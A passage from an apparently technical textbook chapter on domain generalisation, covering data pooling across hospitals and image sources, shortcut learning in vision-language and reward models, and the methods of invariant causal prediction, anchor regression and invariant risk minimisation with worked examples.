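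Some of the gain may instead come from the disease becoming more common in the training set as a whole when healthy patients are discarded. A model will then flag more people as sick, which raises accuracy on sick patients, often the group with the lowest accuracy, whether or not the model was using the hospital to predict disease.

Balancing can also fail when an image does not clearly indicate where it was taken. Suppose the scanner at A produces cloudier images and the disease also makes images cloudy. A model that cannot reliably identify the scanner will tend to mistake healthy patients at A for sick ones and sick patients at B for healthy ones, even if the disease is equally common at both. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work on this kind of failure and offer evidence from only one of nine labels. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung,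 and the networks trained on that label were the least informative about the hospital. A classifier could identify the hospital from their representations 93% of the time, against 99% for other labels.

### Choosing which source to add

Hospitals that want more data usually have a choice of partners. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this choice using records from 12 American intensive care units. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using 1,500 records from each hospital. With logistic regression, adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

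Shen and colleagues explain such results as a trade-off between more data and data that resembles the test hospital. They prove that adding a sufficiently different source moves the training distribution away from the test distribution, which raises an upper bound on the error. The bound can rise without the error rising, so the proof shows how adding data could reduce accuracy but does not predict when it will.

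In a simpler problem, the break-even point can be calculated exactly. Suppose a hospital estimates the average blood pressure of its patients from a sample of $n$, and can add $m$ patients from another hospital whose true average differs by $d$. If blood pressure has variance $\sigma^2$ at both hospitals, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$ without the extra patients and

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m\,d}{n+m}\right)^2$$

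with them. The first term shrinks as the sample grows, while the second is the error that the other hospital's patients introduce. Comparing the two expressions shows that pooling helps when

$$d^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With a standard deviation of 15 points and 100 patients from each hospital, pooling helps if the true averages differ by less than about 2.1 points. With 10,000 patients from each, the limit is about 0.21 points. Adding data from the same partner hospital can therefore improve accuracy for a small hospital and reduce it for a large one.

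Prediction models have no such simple formula, so Shen and colleagues looked for a measure of similarity that would identify good partners for pooling data. They trained a classifier to tell one hospital's records from another's, and used its average confidence to measure how different the two were. The easier it was to separate two hospitals, the worse a model trained at one tended to perform at the other. The correlation was weak, at −0.30, and accounted for about 9% of the variation, but more obvious measures, such as differences in age, sex, race and death rates, showed no significant correlation.

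The classifier worked equally well with and without the patients' outcomes, so a developer needs only unlabelled records from the target hospital. Because it still requires those records, the classifier is a tool for domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

At one hospital, a logistic regression trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the available hospitals left the AUC unchanged. The kind of model also mattered. At another hospital, a neural network gained slightly even from the three least similar sources.

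The average again hid differences between patients. At the hospital where adding data from the three most similar partners raised the AUC to 0.855, accuracy on the worst-served subgroup fell from 75% to 50%. At the other hospital, the same strategy raised accuracy on the worst-served subgroup from 58% to 83%. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some subgroups were small and these figures are uncertain.

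### Mixing image and caption sources

Developers of large pretrained models pool data on a far greater scale. CLIP learns from captioned images, mostly from the web, to give each image a representation similar to its caption's. It can then classify a new image without further training by finding the class name whose representation is most similar to the image's.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They tested the models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on four variants of it, including one made up of sketches of the same kinds of object.

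To separate robustness from general accuracy, the team compared models with equal accuracy on ImageNet. If two models both score 40% there, but one scores 20% on sketches and the other 30%, the second is more robust to that change of style. When sketch accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on different amounts of data from one source fall roughly on a line. A higher line means the source gives more robustness.

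No source had the highest line on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and the Reddit data did best on objects photographed against unusual backgrounds or from unusual angles. A model trained on several sources did not combine their strengths. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed equal amounts of data from Flickr and from LAION, a collection gathered from across the web, the line fell between those of the two sources. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs instead of 15 million barely moved it.

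Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave points on the same line as a single model trained on the equal mixture. Pooling the data therefore produced about as much robustness as training separate models and averaging their outputs.

A bigger pool can still raise a model's accuracy on both photographs and sketches, which moves the model along the line without raising the line itself. Mixing sources can also be a sensible precaution when nobody knows what change to expect, because the mixture is more robust than the weaker source in each case, though less robust than the better one.

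### Removing a style from the training data

Each of those sources contained many kinds of image, so a good score on sketches could mean that the model had seen sketches in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing a whole style from the training data. The study separated natural images, mainly photographs, from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures.

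The researchers first labelled 19,000 images from LAION and 12,000 from the usual test sets by hand, then trained classifiers to recognise natural images and renditions. They applied the classifiers to about 200 million LAION images, with strict thresholds to exclude doubtful cases, and obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the LAION images, compared with at least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set. An earlier study had removed near-duplicates of test images from LAION and found that CLIP still performed well, but at least 6.4% of the images left in that training set were renditions.

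Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size and tested them on images of each style. They had also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Training set of 57 million images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
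| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained on natural images, without renditions, was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as a model trained on a random sample. This ratio held at every training size from 4 to 57 million images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, which they could not test. More than half of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to renditions therefore came from training on images of the same style or with elements of it. The model trained on natural images still generalised somewhat, but much less than earlier work had assumed.

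Pooling was most useful in the middle rows of the table. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point and raised it on renditions by 23 points. These results may differ from the X-ray results because knowing which hospital took an X-ray was a strong clue to the diagnosis, while knowing that a picture is a drawing probably gives less of a clue to what it depicts.

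The best proportion is uncertain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for the mixture with the best overall performance on the two styles. They give the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text, but as between 1:1 and 3:1 in the caption of the corresponding graph. An equal split is the only ratio in both ranges. The best mixture also depends on how much weight a developer gives to each style.

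In a further experiment, the team added renditions to a fixed set of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so some of what a model learns from photographs carries over. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, but the gains soon levelled off.

### Shortcuts in models trained on very large pools

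A model trained on a pool that covers nearly every style could still depend on misleading cues within a style. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests for this with questions such as what the weather is like in a sunny picture of someone holding an umbrella. The team began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o to pick out errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.

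For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue present. Such a drop is stronger evidence than a wrong answer alone, because it shows that accuracy changes with the cue. The 124 questions that met this criterion make up the benchmark.

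Two open models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, scored 37.9%, slightly above the 37.1% of the best proprietary model. Random guessing would give 40.7%. The 15 models tested correctly answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources. The team chose questions on which GPT-4o had picked a tempting wrong answer, and other models probably tended to pick the same answer, which would help explain the scores below chance. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

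GPT-4o improved from 16.1% to 41.9% when it was told to look for misleading cues and not rely on them. Further training helped more. The team trained two smaller models on generated images for some of the cues and tested them on questions about other cues. The table gives the results for one of them, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Further training | Questions with unfamiliar misleading cues | Ordinary questions |
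|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Misleading cues only | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Misleading cues and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The team takes the drop on ordinary questions as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. The drop may also occur because a model trained only on questions where the obvious answer is wrong learns to avoid obvious answers. Mixing in ordinary questions gave results between the two extremes, much as mixing sources did for CLIP.

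### Reward models that ignore the picture

Broad pretraining also does not prevent a model from learning new shortcuts when developers later train it on a narrower dataset. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model or to choose between its answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They started with a pretrained 8-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on one of three datasets of paired better and worse answers.

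The reward models picked the better answer 91.4% of the time on average for new examples from the dataset they were trained on, and 68.1% of the time for the other two datasets. Guessing would give 50%. Many of the choices did not depend on the image. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on the same dataset fell by only 1.2 percentage points. In one dataset, the worse answers were good answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often added descriptive details that the question had not asked for. A model could learn to reject such details without checking them against the image.

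To measure the effect of these text-only shortcuts, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a model given only the text chose correctly. The ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right.

Increasing the training set from 3,000 to 79,000 questions from the largest dataset raised average accuracy on the other two datasets only from 78.8% to 79.3%. A model trained on 16,000 questions from the dataset with inserted errors reached only 53.9% on the other two. The way the examples were made therefore seems to have mattered much more than their number.

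Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training a text-only model alongside the main one. Each example's loss is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{main}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{main}}$ are the losses of the text-only model and the main model on that example. If the text-only model has a loss of 2 and the main model a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.25. Examples that cannot be judged from the text alone therefore have more influence. Average accuracy over the six combinations of a training dataset with a different test dataset rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the familiar datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

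The shortcuts made answer selection worse. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question in a helpfulness test and used a reward model to select one. The average score was 73.3 without selection, 69.6 with the ordinary reward model trained on the dataset with inserted errors, and 73.8 with the reweighted version. Each reward model was trained on a single preference dataset, so these experiments don't show whether merging the three datasets would have weakened the shortcuts or added new ones.

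## Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), a method from Peters and colleagues, uses each example's recorded environment to find variables whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment. It works on named variables, such as a patient's age or a gene's activity, rather than on pixels.

### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation shows how a variable gets its value from its direct causes and from noise, which stands for all other influences. Suppose that on the farms of a region, the amount of fertiliser $X_1$ affects the harvest $Y$, and the harvest affects sales $X_2$. If we measure each variable as a deviation from its average, a simple model is

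$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

where the noise terms are independent. The equations have a direction: using more fertiliser changes the harvest, but advertising that raises sales does not.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. A government that rations fertiliser replaces the first equation with a fixed value, while a subsidy that only some farmers claim might make $N_1$ more variable. Environments can differ because of interventions that nobody planned or recorded, and users of ICP do not need to know which variables these interventions affected.

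The method rests on one claim. If no intervention changes the equation for $Y$ or its noise, the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same in every environment. A farm with $X_1 = x$ has a harvest of $x + N_Y$, however much fertiliser other farms use and whatever happens to sales. More generally, a set of variables $S$ is invariant if

$$P(Y^e \mid X_S^e = x) = P(Y^f \mid X_S^f = x)$$

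for every pair of environments $e$ and $f$ and every value $x$ that can occur in both.

The claim covers only the complete set of direct causes. If rain also affects the harvest, and farmers adjust their fertiliser to the rain, the relation between fertiliser and harvest can change with the weather if rain is left out. The relation between the label and its effects, such as sales, is often unstable too, as it was for the device's reading in the dust example.

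### The algorithm

ICP has four steps:

1. List every subset of the input variables, including the empty set, and choose a significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
2. For each subset, test the hypothesis that it is invariant. In the faster of two versions for linear models, this means fitting one regression to the merged data and checking whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
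3. Reject the subsets that fail the test at level $\alpha$ and keep the others.
4. Return the variables that belong to every subset kept.

Suppose all three noise terms have variance 1 in the first farming region. The table shows what ICP would do with unlimited data from that region and a second one. Each pair of numbers gives a quantity's value in the first region, then the second.

| Variables in the set | Second region: $N_1$ has variance 4 | Second region: $N_2$ has variance 3 | Second region: both changes |
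|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected (variance of $Y$: 2, 5) | Kept (2, 2) | Rejected (2, 5) |
| $X_1$ | Kept (weight: 1, 1) | Kept (1, 1) | Kept (1, 1) |
| $X_2$ | Rejected (weight: 0.67, 0.83) | Rejected (0.67, 0.40) | Rejected (0.67, 0.63) |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Kept (weight on $X_2$: 0.5, 0.5) | Rejected (0.5, 0.25) | Rejected (0.5, 0.25) |
| **ICP returns** | $X_1$ | Nothing | $X_1$ |

Let $S^*$ be an invariant set, such as the direct causes of $Y$, and $\hat S$ the set that ICP returns. Peters and colleagues prove that

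$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The output contains only variables that all the kept sets share, so if $S^*$ passes its test, the output is a subset of $S^*$. A valid test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the output is a subset of $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The procedure may run thousands of tests, but this guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$ and so needs no correction for multiple testing.

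In simulations covering 100 settings, ICP kept its rate of false causes to the guaranteed 5%. Every other method tested had a rate of 40% or more in some settings. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of causes, doing this best in 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-normal noise did best in 54.

Peters and colleagues also used ICP to look for yeast genes that affect other genes. They treated 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and strains with a single gene deleted as the other, then checked their predictions on strains they had held back. Six of the eight effects that ICP found were correct. Random guessing would have been right 9% of the time, and the rival methods got at most two out of eight right. When they relaxed a requirement that the model fit the data well, ICP found 21 effects, of which nine were correct.

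### Why ICP often returns too few variables

ICP can satisfy its guarantee by returning the empty set. With a single environment it almost always does, because the empty set is then invariant. The second column of the table shows the same problem with two environments. Noisier sales figures do not change the distribution of harvests, so the data provide no basis for ICP to identify fertiliser as a cause.

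Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP could identify with unlimited data, and merging environments can only shrink it. But merging leaves more examples for each test, so Peters and colleagues describe pooling as a trade-off between statistical power and the ability to identify causes. They prove that ICP can identify every direct cause if, for example, the environments include a separate intervention on each input variable that changes that variable's average.

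One of their examples shows why that last condition matters. The label is the sum of two causes and noise, and the second cause is the negative of the first plus its own noise. If the noise terms of the two causes have the same distribution, fixing either cause at its average of zero leaves the label's distribution unchanged. ICP then returns no causes, even though the interventions affected both.

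It is also a difficulty when variables can substitute for each other. If test scores and school grades contain much the same information, one kept set may include only the scores and another only the grades, so their intersection contains neither. Peters and colleagues analysed which of 4,739 American pupils went on to earn a degree, using pupils who lived near a four-year college and pupils who lived further away as the two environments. Of 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree had effects clearly different from zero across all of these sets.

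### The cost of testing every subset

A set of $p$ input variables has $2^p$ subsets, so each extra variable doubles the number of tests. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports that ICP took about 2.3 seconds to test the 1,024 subsets of ten variables. At that rate, 30 variables would take four weeks and 40 variables nearly 80 years. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) also found exponential growth on random causal graphs with 3 to 20 variables.

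Limiting the size of the sets greatly reduces the number to test. Thirty variables have about a billion subsets, but only 4,526 of these have three members or fewer. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first selected ten candidate causes for each gene and then tested sets of at most three. Such shortcuts add the assumption that the selection keeps the true causes.

A greedy search changes the set one step at a time instead of testing every subset. According to *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), its running time grows far more slowly, but it cannot reconsider a move it has rejected, so it becomes more error-prone as the number of variables grows at a fixed sample size. There may be no general way around this problem. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that no algorithm can find invariant sets with both reasonable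 computing time and a reasonable amount of data unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The result holds even if only one invariant solution exists.

### Hidden common causes and other hard cases

Hidden common causes can make ICP reject the true cause. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an example in which a hidden variable $H$ affects both the input and the label:

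$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $A$ is $-1$ in one environment and $+1$ in the other, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. Within each environment, a regression of $Y$ on $X$ has a slope of 2, because a high $X$ indicates a high $H$. Between the environments, the averages of $X$ and $Y$ both rise by 2, which is a slope of 1. No single regression line fits both environments, so ICP rejects $X$. It also rejects the empty set, because the average of $Y$ changes, so it returns no predictors.

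Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for this situation, which is whether some coefficient $\gamma$ gives $Y - \gamma X$ the same distribution in every environment. In the example, $\gamma = 1$ does. But ordinary regression cannot find this coefficient, and the time needed for a grid search grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

The central claim fails when there are interventions on the label. If a pest destroys part of the harvest in one region, even the complete set of causes is no longer invariant. If this happens in only a few environments, researchers can keep a set that is invariant across all the others, but they must know the maximum number of environments affected.

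When the assumptions fail, ICP often rejects every set of variables and returns nothing, so it makes no false claim. Peters and colleagues also show that, under some further conditions, any variables it does return are still direct or indirect causes of the label.

With limited data the result can be worse, for example when label noise varies between environments. In the earlier dust example, the noise in lung damage has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP tends to reject exposure, the true cause. Predicting from the device's reading alone gives an error variance of 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. Adding exposure to the reading gives 0.91 and 0.95. With 100 examples from each environment, the tests would usually keep both sets of predictors, and ICP would return the only variable in both, the device's reading, which is an effect of the label.

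A predictor restricted to the causes of a label is uninformative when the label causes all the inputs. If a doctor predicts a disease only from its symptoms, for example, such a predictor would give every patient the same answer. But a symptom can also be stable across environments. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of patients with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom of skin cancer appears but may leave another unchanged. The causes of the cancer and the unchanged symptom then form an invariant set that predicts better than the causes alone.

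The first column of the farming table contains such a case. Fertiliser alone and fertiliser with sales both pass the test, but adding sales halves the mean squared error, from 1 to 0.5. For prediction, a developer might prefer the most accurate of the kept sets to their intersection. However, sales figures may be noisier in the next region, and if the variance of $N_2$ rises above 3, the rule that uses sales does worse than the rule that uses fertiliser alone.

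A few labelled examples from the new environment can help choose between such sets. Kostin and colleagues show that, for linear regression, the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the sets, and no method can choose reliably with fewer.

### Anchor regression

A predictor based on causes has the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Real changes usually have limits, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression to protect against shifts up to a chosen size. It requires a variable $A$, the anchor, that none of the other variables influence, such as a record of the environment. The weights $b$ minimise

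$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big],$$

where $P_A$ keeps the part of a quantity that a linear function of $A$ can predict, and $\mathrm{Id} - P_A$ keeps the rest. If $A$ records the environment, the first term is the variance of the errors within environments, and the second penalises an average error that differs from zero in any environment. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula is ordinary regression on the pooled data. Larger values put more weight on the differences between environments.

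In the example with the hidden common cause, the best weight on $X$ is $(4 + \gamma)/(2 + \gamma)$. The table shows the mean squared error in a new environment where $X$ shifts by a fixed amount.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on $X$ | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (pooled regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
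| Unlimited (causal weight) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ is the best of the four for a shift of 2, but the causal weight does better than it once the shift exceeds about 3.5.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for linear structural equations, the quantity that anchor regression minimises is exactly the highest error over a bounded set of shifts:

$$C^\gamma = \big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top] M^\top \big\}.$$

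The vector $v$ contains the amounts that an intervention adds to the equations, and the matrix $M$ describes how strongly the anchor shifted each variable in training. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right-hand side minus the left-hand side has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, the condition limits the shift in $X$ to at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, or about 2.2 when $\gamma = 5$. The set contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, so the guarantee does not cover a variable that never shifted or a change in the coefficients.

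The anchor may affect the label or the hidden variables directly, which makes the method usable in some cases where ICP fails. The causal weight is also not always the safe choice. If the environments in the example shift $H$ instead of $X$, the anchor weight moves towards 3 as $\gamma$ grows, away from the causal weight of 1. If $H$ shifts by 2, the causal weight has an error of 21, compared with 5 for pooled regression.

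### Causal features against all features

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why pooled training often beats invariant methods on realistic data: the available environments seldom identify the invariant variables, and a predictor restricted to those variables may be inaccurate. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined the second problem by choosing the causal variables from existing research, so their main test did not depend on an algorithm to find them.

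Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they compared models trained on all features with models trained on two smaller sets. The "causal" set contained only features that almost certainly affect the label and are unlikely to be affected by it. The "arguably causal" set added features whose influence on the label was plausible or might run both ways. For diabetes, where the environments were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and past smoking, and 17 were arguably causal, including obesity. They trained about 42,000 models of many types and selected among them without using data from the test environment.

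Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. Their accuracy also fell significantly less than that of the causal models in 7 tasks. In 7 tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the most common label. Adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks where the researchers had identified such effects. The researchers ran ICP on six tasks, and it returned no variables in five of them.

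The smaller sets often left out most of the information. In predicting hospital deaths, 5 of 7,491 features were causal. To check that misclassifying a few features had not decided the outcome, Nastl and Hardt removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. The improvement came from dropping the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

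Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions seldom hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theory. Causal relations can vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Nastl and Hardt also suggest that if environments differ only in the weight of each case, the best classifier in one is the best in all, and standard models come close to it. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, as under covariate shift, but the best classifier can change if they also depend on the label.

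Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examining three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relations to the label, while many non-causal features were almost perfectly stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some features were misclassified or that hidden common causes were present. A single cause can also look unstable when the comparison leaves out other causes, because the theory guarantees stability only for the complete set.

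Both sides therefore agree that the conditions for causal invariance did not hold in these datasets. The reply shows why the full models had an advantage, but it does not help a developer pick better features in advance. Its example of a causal model winning uses synthetic data, in which the label is a weighted sum of one "causal" feature, several "non-causal" ones and noise, and the weights on the non-causal features change sign in the test data. If this sum is read as a structural equation, the "non-causal" features are direct causes whose effects reverse, so the experiment demonstrates the value of stable features rather than causal ones.

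## Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns its own features, whereas ICP chooses among given variables. IRM searches for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

### One classifier for all environments

Let $\Phi$ be a representation and $w$ a classifier that turns its features into a prediction. The full predictor, written $w \circ \Phi$, applies one after the other. By Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single classifier $w$ satisfies

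$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

In the dust example, a representation that keeps only exposure $X_1$ meets this condition, because the best weight on exposure is 1 in both training environments. A representation that keeps only the device's reading $X_2$ fails, because the best weight is 20/21 when $s = 10$ and 40/41 when $s = 20$. A representation that keeps both inputs also fails.

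For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best prediction from a set of features is the expected label given those features. The condition is then equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^f \mid \Phi(X^f) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $f$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. This is less strict than ICP, which compares whole distributions and so tends to reject exposure in the dust example. IRM accepts it, since workers with exposure $x$ have an expected damage of $x$ in both.

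A representation can pass the test and still be useless. If the average label is the same everywhere, a representation that discards the whole input passes. IRM therefore looks for the lowest total risk among the predictors that pass:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}},$$

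where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. With a single training environment, the constraint makes no difference and IRM reduces to ordinary training.

Invariant risk minimisation is a two-level optimisation problem. The outer level searches over representations and classifiers, and each constraint contains another minimisation over all the classifiers that could be applied to the current representation. Solving the problem directly would require finding the best classifier for every environment each time the representation changes, which is impractical for a neural network.

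### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, that ordinary gradient descent can train. They first replace the constraint with a penalty $D$ that measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

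With squared error and a linear classifier, the best classifier in each environment has an exact formula,

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big],$$

so an obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. The dust example shows why this works badly. Take the features $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which uses exposure alone. The number $c$ controls how much of the device's reading the representation lets through, and the right value is 0. The best classifier in an environment with variance $s$ has the weights $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(c(s+1))$, so the squared distance is

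$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier makes up for it with a larger weight, and the distance grows without limit. At exactly $c = 0$ the reading disappears, $w$ is optimal, and the distance drops to zero. Gradient descent would never find this point, because the penalty pushes $c$ away from it on both sides. (For large $c$, Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero, but by this formula it approaches $(s/(s+1))^2$.)

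The formula for $w^e_\Phi$ comes from the normal equations, which state that the errors of the best linear classifier are uncorrelated with every feature. The difficulty comes from the matrix inverse, so the next step is to leave the equations unsolved and measure how badly $w$ violates them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big] w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big] \Big\|^2.$$

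This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2 s^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does. The table compares the two penalties for $s = 10$.

| $c$ | Squared distance between classifiers | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new penalty can be reduced without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling the classifier's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by four, and repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. Fixing the classifier $w$ in advance prevents this rescaling. In principle, fixing it doesn't restrict the possible predictors, because any change to the classifier can be moved into the representation.

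The fixed classifier can even be the single number 1, so that $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is enough for linear predictors. A weight vector $v$ is an invariant linear predictor for some linear representation if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e,$$

which means that, for convex losses, no environment's risk would fall if all the weights were scaled up or down together.

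For squared error and $w = 1$, the normal-equation penalty is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$, up to a constant factor. That derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the final form:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \Big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big\|^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the objective is pooled training with equal weight for each environment. For each environment, an IRMv1 program multiplies the model's output by a dummy variable equal to 1, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that variable, and adds the gradient's square to the loss. Squaring the gradient from one random batch would overestimate the penalty because it also squares the noise. The program therefore multiplies the gradients from two separate batches, which gives the correct penalty on average.

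IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would lower the risk, while the definition compares $w$ with every possible classifier. A model that always outputs zero passes the check even if the average label is far from zero, because rescaling zero changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to rule out such models, but left open whether other models that fail the definition could have low risk and still pass the check. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues later found such models in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021).

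Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, take a different approach to the two-level problem. They keep a separate classifier for each environment, predict with the average of all of them, and update each in turn to lower the risk in its own environment. They prove that if training reaches a point where no change to any one classifier would lower the risk in its environment, the average is an invariant predictor. The proof covers many nonlinear classifiers, but no known procedure is guaranteed to reach such a point.

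### The penalty with one feature

With a single feature $Z$ and the predictor $\Phi = aZ$, the derivative in the penalty for squared error is

$$2a\big(a\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2] - \mathbb{E}[ZY]\big).$$

The penalty in an environment is zero if $a = 0$ or if $a = \mathbb{E}[ZY]/\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$, the regression weight in that environment. A non-zero $a$ therefore makes the penalty zero in every environment only if the regression weight is the same in all of them.

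The table applies this to the dust data. Pooled regression gives the device's reading the weight 30/31 when that reading is the only input.

| Predictor | Risk, $s = 10$ | Risk, $s = 20$ | Penalty, $s = 10$ | Penalty, $s = 20$ |
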